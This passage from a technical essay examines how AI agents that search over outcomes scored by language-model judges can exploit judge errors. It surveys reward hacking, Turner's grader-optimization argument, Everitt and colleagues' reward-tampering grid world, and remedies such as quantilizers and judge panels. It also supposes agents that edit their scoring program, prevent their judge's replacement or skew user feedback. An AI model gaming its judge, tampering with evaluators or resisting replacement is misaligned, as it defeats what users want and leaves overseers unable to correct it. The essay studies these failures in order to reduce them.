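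They traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data, where the recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The predictor therefore underestimated the effect of each action, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 82%. Without retraining, a check that compared the planned actions with the predicted movements raised success to 76%.

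Longer planning was harmful only in some cases. Of thirteen combinations of predictor, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14 to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six ended up failing at most 8% of such problems.

A better judge might not have prevented these failures. Plans that failed were predicted to get about as close to the goal as plans that succeeded, and tests for unusual predicted states were only slightly better at telling them apart. A language model given an accurate description of the predicted states would presumably score both kinds of plan highly, and those scores would be correct for the states described.

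Acting in the real environment can expose a predictor's error. On Wall, the planner reached 88% success when each search stopped after 10 rounds and the agent could plan again from wherever the first plan left it. Most web agents also replan after every action, but replanning doesn't correct a judge that misreads the real outcome.

### Agents that compare only three candidates

Many of the web, desktop and phone agents discussed so far compare about three candidates at each step, far fewer than in most of these experiments. By Gao and colleagues' measure, choosing the best of three gives a KL divergence of 0.43, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. In the normal model, the winner of three is worth 0.60 and scores 1.20. An error that affects one candidate in 1,000 appears among the three only 0.3% of the time. More search can still be worthwhile at this scale. Koh and colleagues' web agent,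 which used a prompted judge, kept improving when they raised its limit from five pages to twenty.

The risk grows over a task, however. An agent that compares three candidates at each of 50 steps considers 150 in total, and the chance that at least one has the rare error is about 14%. A bad step often only wastes time, but it may also submit an order or end the task too early.

Real judges can also make serious mistakes far more often than once in 1,000 candidates. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failures and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of three failing candidates 27% of the time, and at least one of twenty 88% of the time. Candidates from the same proposer tend to be similar, so the judge's errors are probably not independent, and the true figures would be lower. Still, accepting unfinished work was the most common failure of Nguyen and colleagues' desktop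 agents, which compared only three candidates per step.

The number of candidates may also understate the amount of selection, because developers often train language models using scores from a reward model or another language model. This training is itself a long search for output that the judge rates highly. Gao and colleagues also tested this kind of training and found that true value rose and then fell as the judge's score increased. During training, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, but three candidates from a trained proposer may still reflect far more selection than three from an untrained one.

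Developers commonly limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true value as stopping training earlier. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because some models can then stay arbitrarily close to the starting point and score arbitrarily high while doing no better than the starting model on true value. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model.

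Whether a trained proposer causes problems in a short search depends on the agent's judge. If that judge resembles the one used to train the proposer, all three candidates may contain whatever both judges overrate, and choosing among them can't remove it. A judge with different weaknesses might rank the affected candidates lower. Researchers could measure this by training copies of one proposer against different judges and running the same three-candidate search with each.

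## Does the agent pursue the stated goal or the judge's score?

If the judge rated every outcome correctly, an agent that pursued the stated goal and an agent that pursued the judge's score would choose the same actions. Their choices can differ only when the judge rates some outcomes incorrectly, and longer searches find more of those outcomes. We can test whether the agent's choice depends on a part of the system by changing only that part and seeing whether the agent chooses a different action.

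### Changing one part at a time

The formula J(g, f(s, a)) treats the judge as a single function, but developers assemble that function from several parts. Written out in full, the agent's rule is

> Choose the action a in A that maximises h(M(p, g, f(s, a))).

Here M is the judge model, p is the value prompt, and h converts the model's answers into a number, for example by counting "on track" as 0.5 and averaging.

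Take an invented agent that answers support tickets. A customer ordered a blue kettle and received a red one, and the agent's goal is "leave the customer satisfied". It can refund the money or send a blue kettle. The predictor returns "Refund issued. Ticket closed." for one action and "Replacement ordered. Ticket open until delivery." for the other. Out of ten answers about the refund, the judge gives five "complete" and five "wrong", for a score of 0.50. The replacement gets nine "on track" and one "wrong", for a score of 0.45, so the agent refunds the money. Each row below makes one change to this starting point:

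| Part changed | Change | Refund | Replacement | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.45 | Refund |
| Goal text | "Get the customer the kettle they ordered" | 0.00 | 0.45 | Replacement |
| Judge model | One that is less impressed by closed tickets | 0.30 | 0.45 | Replacement |
| Value prompt | Adds an example of a customer annoyed by a refund | 0.20 | 0.45 | Replacement |
| Numbers | "On track" counts as 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Replacement |
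| Predictor | Also describes the customer's likely reply | 0.10 | 0.50 | Replacement |
| Proposer | Adds "send a blue kettle by courier today" (0.75) | 0.50 | 0.45 | Courier |

Every change leads to a different action. The user wants the same thing in every row except the goal-text row, and a refund would please this customer as much as before.

The invented numbers show only that each part can matter. Some real experiments come close to this test, such as Koh and colleagues' comparison of scorers in an otherwise unchanged web agent. But they report success rates, and an agent could complete the same number of tasks with two different judges while choosing different actions on half of them.

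The test also needs a control, because judges that sample their answers vary from run to run. If the answers in the kettle case are independent draws with the frequencies given, the unchanged agent scores the refund higher in only 55% of runs. It scores the replacement higher in 32%, and the two tie in the rest. A single switch after a change to the value prompt would therefore prove little. An experimenter would have to run the agent many times with each prompt and compare how often each action scores higher.

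### What the test can and can't show

The test suggests that several parts, including the goal text and the judge model, jointly determine what the search maximises.

A component can affect the agent's action without belonging to its objective. If a chess program considers fewer moves, it may play a worse one, but its objective is still to win. A stricter version of the test gives the judge a fixed list of predicted outcomes and checks whether their ranking changes when a component is changed. Changing the goal text, the judge model, the value prompt or the numbers can reorder the list, but changing the proposer can't, because it only affects which outcomes are on the list. The predictor determines how the list describes those outcomes.

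A negative result is also weak evidence, because a new value prompt that makes no difference to the kettle case may still matter for the next ticket.

The test also cannot distinguish an agent that pursues the goal using an imperfect judge from one that pursues the judge's score, since replacing the judge would change the actions of both. Someone who picks restaurants from reviews would go elsewhere if the reviews were different, but they want a good meal, so they would ignore a review they learned was fake. The distinction depends on how the agent treats the judge's mistakes, which is the subject of a debate that began in 2022.

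### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, considered systems in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. Suppose designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in making an actor whose only aim is a high grade. A plan can earn a high grade by producing many diamonds or by causing the grader to overestimate how many it will produce. The actor has no reason to favor real diamonds, so if the plan with the highest grade exploits an error in the grader, the actor will prefer that plan.

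Turner concluded that such an actor is aligned to the evaluations, not to diamonds. He called this design grader optimization. The design makes the optimizer's curse worse because the actor deliberately searches for overrated plans instead of finding them by chance.

His main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while in the other he cares about the work and behavior themselves. At first both boys act the same way. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates any plan that involves him slightly higher, and the boy who cares about her evaluations starts spending time near the gym teacher. Once he is clever enough, he studies how she evaluates plans and finds that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard would make her give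 a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other boy has no reason to write the scribbles, because doing so wouldn't count as working hard or behaving well.

The argument applies even when the agent can't interfere with the grader. For example, the grade could be the rating Albert Einstein would have given a plan after long thought, and nobody can now influence Einstein. The argument concerns what the finished agent aims at, not the use of grades to train it. Turner holds that training with rewards shapes an agent's habits of thought without necessarily making it want rewards.

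Choosing the best-rated of a few plans doesn't count as grader optimization either. Turner gives the example of considering five things to do with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader optimizer only if his sole aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Turner noticed that simpler goals don't seem to make a reliable grader easier to build. A sufficiently capable actor with enough plans to choose from could fool a grader for petting dogs or moving a strawberry, as well as one for human values in general. He took this as a sign that the problem comes from the design, in which one part of the system tries to trick another and the designers must spend effort defending the grader against an actor they built. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident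 even if the grader were reasonably smarter. He expected the problem to be fairly mild when the set of possible actions is small.

### Shah's replies and Turner's answer

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that this was an important argument about systems that search a large space of plans. He didn't accept that people should therefore avoid building them, because the alternative can fail in a similar way. Somebody has to give the second boy his values, and the attempt may go slightly wrong. The boy might value difficult tasks that require hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

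The same can happen with diamonds. In Arbital's example, an agent in training holds up a picture of diamonds. Its trainers may mistake the picture for real diamonds and reward the agent, which may then learn to value such pictures. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. The trainers' evaluation errors have become part of the agent's values, even though no grader is involved after training.

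Shah also argued that a grader only has to be robust enough that the particular agent can't exploit its errors. A good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and it could reject plans that would make the agent much more capable without improving the grader to match.

Turner answered that values don't need to be as precise as a grader. In his view, values influence decisions in certain situations, and an agent can lose or weaken one without disaster. People love their mothers without an exactly correct definition of what that means. A grader under attack needs more precision because one badly overrated plan among an enormous number can decide the outcome.

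He accepted that an agent with direct values can make mistakes. The boy who values hard work might die because he let a friend attempt brain surgery to cure his distraction. But the boy would want to avoid this error if he could foresee it. An agent that wants high evaluations instead looks for errors that raise its evaluations.

Shah thought the point of view changed halfway through this comparison. An agent that values clear quartz makes no mistake by its own standards when it produces quartz, and neither does an agent that wants high evaluations when it fools the grader. These are errors only relative to what the designers wanted. Another commenter made the same objection, saying that the agent's idea of diamonds still conflicts with its programmer's, but that this is easy to overlook if the description leaves out the programmer.

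Another participant, who mostly sided with Turner, argued that designing an agent that wants high grades looks like strictly more work than designing one that values diamonds. Both designs require instilling the right aim, but the first also requires a grader the agent can't exploit. Shah replied that both designs need accurate evaluation, because trainers who can't tell real diamonds from pictures will instil the wrong aim. By the end they agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising, though the participant still favoured instilling the values directly.

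Shah's comparison matters most to developers deciding how to train an agent's values. The agents described here usually have a goal written as a sentence and a judge that receives it as input, so the practical question is whether the judge is robust enough for the search that uses it. That depends on how the candidates are produced. WebDreamer's proposer suggests actions to carry out the user's instruction, not to raise the judge's score, and the program compares only a few of them. This is closer to Turner's example of an afternoon with his brother than to grader optimization.

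A developer can remove this protection without changing the judge by using a proposer that learns from the judge's scores, as Wahi's prompt optimizers did. Shah noted that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because the process that produced them may have selected them for the wrong thing.

### High grades for plans and high scores for outcomes

The debate also separated two aims that both involve a score. An agent might want its plan to receive a high grade, or it might want the real outcome to score highly under a fixed rule. In the notation used here, the possible aims are:

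- J(g, f(s, a)), the grade of the predicted outcome;
- J(g, s′), the score the same judge would give the real outcome;
- V(s′), the true value.

When the predictor is unreliable, an agent that wants a high score from the judge can choose a different plan from one that wants the real outcome to score well. Suppose the judge scores the predicted outcomes of two plans at 0.9 and 0.6. In past records, predictions like the 0.9 one came true only half the time, and the real outcome scored 0 the rest of the time. Predictions like the 0.6 one always came true. An agent that wants a high score from the judge chooses the 0.9 plan. An agent that wants the real outcome to score well expects only 0.45 from that plan, so it chooses the 0.6 plan.

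An agent that pursues real outcomes also has a reason to check a suspicious prediction, because an overoptimistic forecast leads to a worse result. An agent that pursues high grades benefits from the optimism and might try to understand the predictor to exploit it.

WebDreamer scores predicted outcomes, but its warning about unreliable predictions and its replanning after every action bring it closer to pursuing the judge's score of the real outcome. Even an agent that cared only about that score, J(g, s′), would treat the judge's reading of the real page as correct by definition, so none of the judge's error would be removed.

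### Today's judge and tomorrow's score

A different failure arises if the agent can alter the judge. In 2011, Daniel Dewey contrasted two ways for an agent to use an evaluator. The agent can predict the score the evaluator will produce in the future and act to raise that score, in which case rewriting the evaluator is an effective strategy. Or it can apply its current evaluator to each predicted future, so that a future in which somebody has rewritten the evaluator gets no credit for the change.

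Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work through the difference in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want only diamonds there. Its reward at time t is

> R_t = θ_diamond,t · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock,t · (rocks in the goal area).

The designers intend θ_diamond to be +1 and θ_rock to be −1, but the agent starts with a faulty function that rewards rocks instead. The agent can switch each value between −1 and +1 by standing on two special tiles. If it visits the user's tile, both values change to the intended ones.

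An agent that maximises the rewards it will actually receive sets both values to +1 and collects everything. The repair is to score all future states with the function the agent has now. If S_t is the state at time t and θ_k stands for the values at the present time k, the agent's objective changes as follows:

> from Σ R(S_t; θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; θ_k)

This agent gains nothing directly from switching the values. But if it foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because that future scores higher under the current function. An agent that plans as if the current function will govern all its later actions has no reason to do this. It doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

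For these results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function does not directly affect anything else in the world and that the reward for a state depends only on that state. To conclude that the foresighted agent has an incentive only to preserve its reward function, they also assume that the function carries no information about how the world will change. Real systems may not meet these conditions. For example, if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

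Applying today's judge removes the incentive to alter the judge for the sake of a higher score. It doesn't remove the incentive to find outcomes that today's judge misreads. Suppose a shopping agent must buy a one-terabyte disk and can edit the program that computes its scores:

| Action | Score the program would return afterwards | Today's judge, reading the predicted outcome | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
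| Buy the disk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Buy a case sold as "1 TB disk case" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Edit the program to return 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the future score edits the program. An agent that evaluates plans with today's judge rejects that edit because it doesn't buy a disk, but then orders the case. Only an agent guided by the true value buys the disk. Everitt and colleagues classify mistakes like ordering the case as gaming, not reward tampering. Turner pointed out that the boy in his story already uses his model of his mother to evaluate futures directly, so using today's judge doesn't answer his objection.

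Most agents that score predicted outcomes use today's judge, because the program calls the judge before acting and does not predict changes to the judge itself. Even so, the wording of the goal can make tampering score well. If a user writes "get a top rating from the quality checker", today's judge may correctly rate tampering with the checker as a way to achieve the goal.

These agents also have little reason to protect their judge from replacement. They look only a few steps ahead, and after each action they plan again with whatever judge is installed. An agent with a longer horizon might predict that its developer will install a different judge, leading to outcomes the current judge would score poorly. It could then give higher ratings to plans that prevent the replacement.

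Dewey also wanted agents to learn what to value. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that his agent keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it with experience. The agent scores each possible future using the utility functions it would find likely if that future came about, then weights the score by the future's probability. The agent can therefore plan to learn more about its goal. But if its learning rule is badly designed, it could also seek out experiences that lead it to an easier goal. One solution Everitt and colleagues discuss is a learning process whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

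A system with a language-model judge might revise its goal text or value prompt after user feedback. An agent that can influence that feedback, for instance by asking only satisfied customers, might then change its own objective without editing any code.

### Have language models made human values easier to specify?

A judge that can rate almost any described outcome is relevant to the older claim that human values are too complicated to write down for a machine. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had weakened this claim. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

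Barnett distinguished two ways an AI system may fail its users. Their instructions may not capture what they want, or the system may not try to follow even accurate instructions. He claimed progress only on the first problem. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, not just what they literally wrote. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

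He thought the change was that a model would now state its judgments openly, where people could use them. A system might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. Openly stated judgments give a developer an actual function, which could in principle be connected to a program that maximises it. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI systems would fail to understand people.

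Barnett cited several earlier works to show that MIRI had once expected this step to be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building and finds that the wish left out her safety and health. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, whose enchanted broom floods a room while filling a cauldron. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also wrote in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human.

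In one of the MIRI replies that Barnett quotes, Soares wrote that he had long seen most of the problem as "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less of it as deciding where to point it. He recalled that people had always expected an advanced AI to work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and observing people, and that the hard part was making it care about those values. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early, and said this changed some of their models of AI.

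The two sides use "specify" differently. For Barnett, people have specified human values when they have an explicit function that evaluates outcomes about as ordinary humans would, with fair accuracy. He couldn't find a short definition in MIRI's own writing, but he quotes an Arbital entry that sets a much higher standard, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A MIRI research agenda from 2017 adds that somebody must build the system to pursue the intended goals, even if it can already work out what they are. By that standard, a model that answers moral questions well supplies information about the goal but doesn't give an agent that goal.

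Both sides can find support in the agenda. It says that writing out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible even for simple tasks, which fits Barnett's account of what MIRI expected. But it compares values with the appearance of cats, which programmers can't define by hand but a system can learn from examples. Language models learned to judge outcomes roughly this way, so their success doesn't contradict the agenda's proposed method.

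An agent that searches over predicted outcomes puts Barnett's suggestion into practice, because the judge supplies the function and the search rule maximises it. This also partly answers Soares, since the program chooses the highest-scoring candidate by construction, whatever goals the judge model itself has. But the search then maximises J, and an ordinary person's level of judgment may not be enough for that. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more, yet he also describes the original problem as finding a function that is safe to optimise. A judge can fail that requirement even if it matches ordinary people on nearly every outcome, because it can still overrate the few that a long search selects.

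One commenter on the essay made this objection, arguing that stronger optimization needs a more exact objective. Barnett's evidence came from a model that answered questions and followed instructions, with little or no search optimizing against its judgments. In a restatement about a year later, he limited his main claim to the behaviour of current language models, which usually carry out instructions as the user intended. That claim can be true of a model taking instructions directly but false of a search that uses the same model as its judge. An experimenter could compare the two cases by giving one model the same goals in both roles, gradually lengthening the search, and having people rate the outcomes without seeing the judge's scores.

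## What reduces the damage from judge error?

Some remedies make the judge's scores more accurate, and others limit the harm a wrong score can do. None eliminates judge error, and several work only if someone supplies information about the goal that is missing from the goal text.

### Training the judge on what happened next

A web page is easier to rate once the agent has seen where it leads. A "Close" button, for example, might dismiss a pop-up or abandon the whole order. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, use this to train a judge without any record of which tasks succeeded. Their method, *self-taught lookahead*, has four steps:

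1. The agent explores a site. At each page s, the proposer suggests several actions, the agent tries them, and the current judge scores the pages they lead to.
2. The program takes the highest of these scores, multiplied by a discount factor γ, as the new target score for s. In symbols, target(s) = γ · max J(g, s′).
3. It writes a training example containing the best action, the page that followed, the judge's reason for that page's score, and the target.
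4. A new judge learns to produce this text and the target score from page s alone.

The trained judge therefore writes a one-step forecast before scoring. It learned from forecasts that describe pages the agent actually reached.

Mendes and Ritter trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They then tested it on 500 new tasks. The agent simply took the highest-scoring action at each step, and a task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded:

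| Judge | GPT-3.5 as proposer | GPT-4o as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 36.6% | 40.6% |

The trained judge roughly matched much larger models at about a tenth of GPT-4o's cost. Its agent was also 37 times cheaper than Language Agent Tree Search and visited half as many pages. Agent Q, a larger system trained on the site's real rewards, scored higher, at 50.5%.

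Adding the judge's reasons to the training data helped more than the target scores did. In a separate comparison, training on the target scores alone raised success from 30% to 34%. Adding the actions and resulting pages gave 32%, and adding the reasons as well gave 42%.

This training can teach a judge where a button leads, but it can't correct a judge that misreads the resulting page, because the targets are the judge's own scores. If the judge mistakes a "1 TB disk case" for a disk, it learns to give higher scores to pages that lead to the case. Even when the judge is unbiased, the optimizer's curse can make the targets too high, because each is the maximum of several noisy scores. If three pages are each worth 0.5 and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score averages about 0.58.

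Repeating the process didn't reliably help. On WebShop, further rounds didn't improve results, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of simulating more than one step on a complex site. In the Game of 24, success on unfamiliar games fell and then rose over four rounds. ForeCritic, the judge trained on executed programs, avoided circular targets by learning from measured results, but few goals written in ordinary words come with such measurements.

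### Using several judges

Asking one judge repeatedly reduces only its random error. Different judges could in principle cancel one another's systematic errors too, but only if they make different mistakes. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

> variance of the average score's error = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging nine judges with independent errors (ρ = 0) reduces the standard deviation of the error to a third of a single judge's. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.39, nine judges reduce it only to about 68%, and no number of judges can bring it below 62%. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

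Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers' families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

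> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

A majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, but these judges tended to be wrong on the same items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that judge without knowing the correct answers.

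Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence than it might seem. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one model per family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten openly available judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. None of model family, prompt style or training seed accounted for the shared errors.

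These experiments used classification and preference tasks, so the correlation between judges' errors could be higher or lower for predicted outcomes of an agent's actions. The correlation strongly affects how well combining judges guards against the rare errors that matter most in long searches. Suppose each of three judges overrates one candidate in 1,000, and the agent uses the middle score, which is too high only when at least two judges overrate the same candidate. That happens for about three candidates in a million if the judges' errors are independent, but for one in 1,000 if all three overrate the same candidates.

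Each extra judge adds computation to every score. A panel's disagreements may be more useful than its average, because they show where the judges are unreliable. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63.1% otherwise. An agent could gather more evidence whenever the judges disagree, but they disagreed on more than two thirds of the items in this test.

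### Choosing at random from the best candidates

An agent can also limit how much a single score can affect its choice. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the agents described here, the judge's score would replace expected utility.

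Suppose q = 0.05 and one candidate in 1,000 under the trusted distribution is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The agent picks from a group that makes up 5% of the distribution, so its chance of picking such a candidate is at most 0.001/0.05, or 2%. An agent that instead takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates picks one 63% of the time.

The same argument gives a general limit. Let T(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

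> P(a) ≤ T(a)/q, and expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under T

With q = 0.1, the agent does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the trusted distribution would, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, so the probability of choosing it is at most n × T(a). Taking the best of 20 therefore gives the same guarantee as q = 0.05, and an agent that compares three candidates does at most three times the expected harm of its proposer.

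The price is lost value when the judge is good. The table uses the judges from the earlier examples, with true values drawn from a standard normal distribution:

| Rule | Perfect judge | Noisy judge | Judge with rare errors | Chance of picking a rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.83 | 2% |
| Random choice from the top 5% | 2.06 | 1.46 | 2.03 | 2% |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 63% |

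If the judge makes no rare errors, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 5% achieves about 36% less than picking the best of 1,000 candidates would. If the judge does make rare errors, the quantilizer does much better, and its result doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the proposer places a wrong order once in 100 attempts, a limit of 20 times that rate still permits wrong orders in 20% of cases. A proposer trained to produce whatever a similar judge rates highly would be a poor choice, because it may already suggest overrated actions often. *When to use quantilization* describes the assumption behind using human behaviour as T, which is that people may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but they shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

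Trusted distributions also make unusual successes unlikely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers drawing plans from a language model that imitates human writing. Such a model is very unlikely to produce a plan for taking over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Prompting it to write as an extremely capable person makes both good plans and some dangerous ones more likely.

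Long tasks weaken the guarantee. If each of 50 independent steps has a 2% chance of a misleading choice, the chance of at least one is 64%. Some harms depend on a combination of actions, and with q = 0.05 a harmful pair can become 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely. An agent could avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but it would then have to predict and judge the whole task in advance. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly when ordinary actions under T tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

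### Tuning the amount of selection

A quantilizer's q doesn't depend on how the judge's errors behave. If a developer can measure some true values, the amount of selection can be fitted to the judge instead. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called HedgeTune. One version uses *soft best-of-n*, which draws a candidate at random but favours high scores. If S_i is the score of candidate i, then

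> probability of choosing i = exp(λ · S_i) / Σ exp(λ · S_j)

When λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, λ = 5 gives probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, while λ = 20 gives 88%, 12% and almost nothing.

To choose λ, a developer collects outputs whose judge scores and true values are both known. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentile ranks and finds the λ at which stronger selection stops raising the average true value. At that λ, the ranks and true values of the outputs the rule selects are no longer correlated. HedgeTune can also tune n in ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true value changes direction at most once as n increases, so a program can find the peak if there is one.

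The first test of the method used 60,000 answers to a single request and a judge with a deliberate fault. The judge's scores were correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true value. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave an average true value about 10% higher than best-of-n did. Further tests used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Where longer searches lowered the true value, tuning found either the best stopping point or a value of λ that avoided the decline. When a higher score from the judge always meant a lower true value, the best setting was no selection.

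Tuning the selection requires a sample of true values. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more expensive model to supply them, but the selection is then tuned to that model's scores and keeps any error the two models share. The experiments used trained reward models and finished answers, and the 10% gain appeared only with dozens of candidates. An agent that compares three predicted outcomes would probably gain less.

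Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot that predicts outcomes before acting. A program, not a language model, scored the predictions for safety and progress, so the errors came from the predictor. The researchers introduced them by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly, or by adding noise to the positions of objects. They compared soft selection with best-of-n on 60 tasks, with 75 candidates per decision:

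| Error in the predictor | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft selection | Safety violations, best-of-n | Safety violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The gains from soft selection are modest, and probably slightly overstated because each row shows a favourable setting among four that the researchers tried on the same tasks. No setting was best for every type of error.

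Even with a perfect predictor, best-of-n completed only 49.8% of tasks safely, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty predictors. The score covered only the next five control steps, so it was an imperfect guide to the whole task even when the predictions were exact. Soft selection may have helped partly by relying less on that score.

Khattar and colleagues also tried refitting the relative weights of safety and progress. In one group of tasks, the new weights raised safe completion at 75 candidates from 70% to 86%. But across all the test tasks, they made little difference for the arm that responded too strongly and worsened results for the arm that responded too weakly.

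### Checking part of the goal outside the judge

A program can check some of the user's requirements so that the judge doesn't have to. If the user wants a one-terabyte disk for under $80 that will last for years, a program can read the capacity and price from the shopping cart. The judge then only has to assess whether the disk will last.

Such checks need a fact that a program can read and a rule for deciding whether it meets the goal. Programming tasks often meet both requirements because the agent can run the code and its tests. Programs can also check deadlines, file formats, spending limits and database entries. In the Game of 24, Mendes and Ritter replaced the judge with a short program that calculates exactly whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and treated its results as the best performance any judge could reach. There is no equivalent program for a goal like "leave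 the customer satisfied", because a program can confirm that the shop issued a refund but not that the customer wanted one.

A check is most reliable when it uses the real state, because a check on a predicted outcome depends on the prediction. In another test, Khattar and colleagues discarded every action that the faulty simulator predicted would break a safety rule, then took the remaining action with the most progress. Unlike a weighted sum, this prevents the agent from trading safety for progress. But unsafe actions still got through when the simulator wrongly predicted that they were safe, and no filter using the same predictions could have caught them. With noisy positions, this happened in 95 decisions when the search considered five candidates and in 161 of the same decisions when it considered 75, because the longer search found more rule-breaking actions that looked safe and scored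 well.

A shopping agent can avoid this by adding the disk to the cart, a step it can undo, and running the check on the real cart before it orders. If the agent can't reach a state where it can run the check without first taking a step it can't undo, the check has to rely on a prediction.

Checks can also be incomplete. Suppose a check removes 90% of the worthless candidates that the judge overrates, reducing them from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The chance that a search through 1,000 candidates includes at least one then falls from 63% to about 10%, but it returns to 63% with 10,000 candidates. Khattar and colleagues cite similar findings for generated code, where wrong programs that pass the tests limit the benefit of drawing more candidates. Checks can also be too strict, like the hand-written ones in *AgentRewardBench* that rejected valid attempts. And someone has to write a good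 check for each goal, which using a judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Acting one step and looking again

An agent that checks the real page after each action replaces its prediction with what it observes. This keeps prediction errors from accumulating over the task, but it doesn't remove the judge's own errors.

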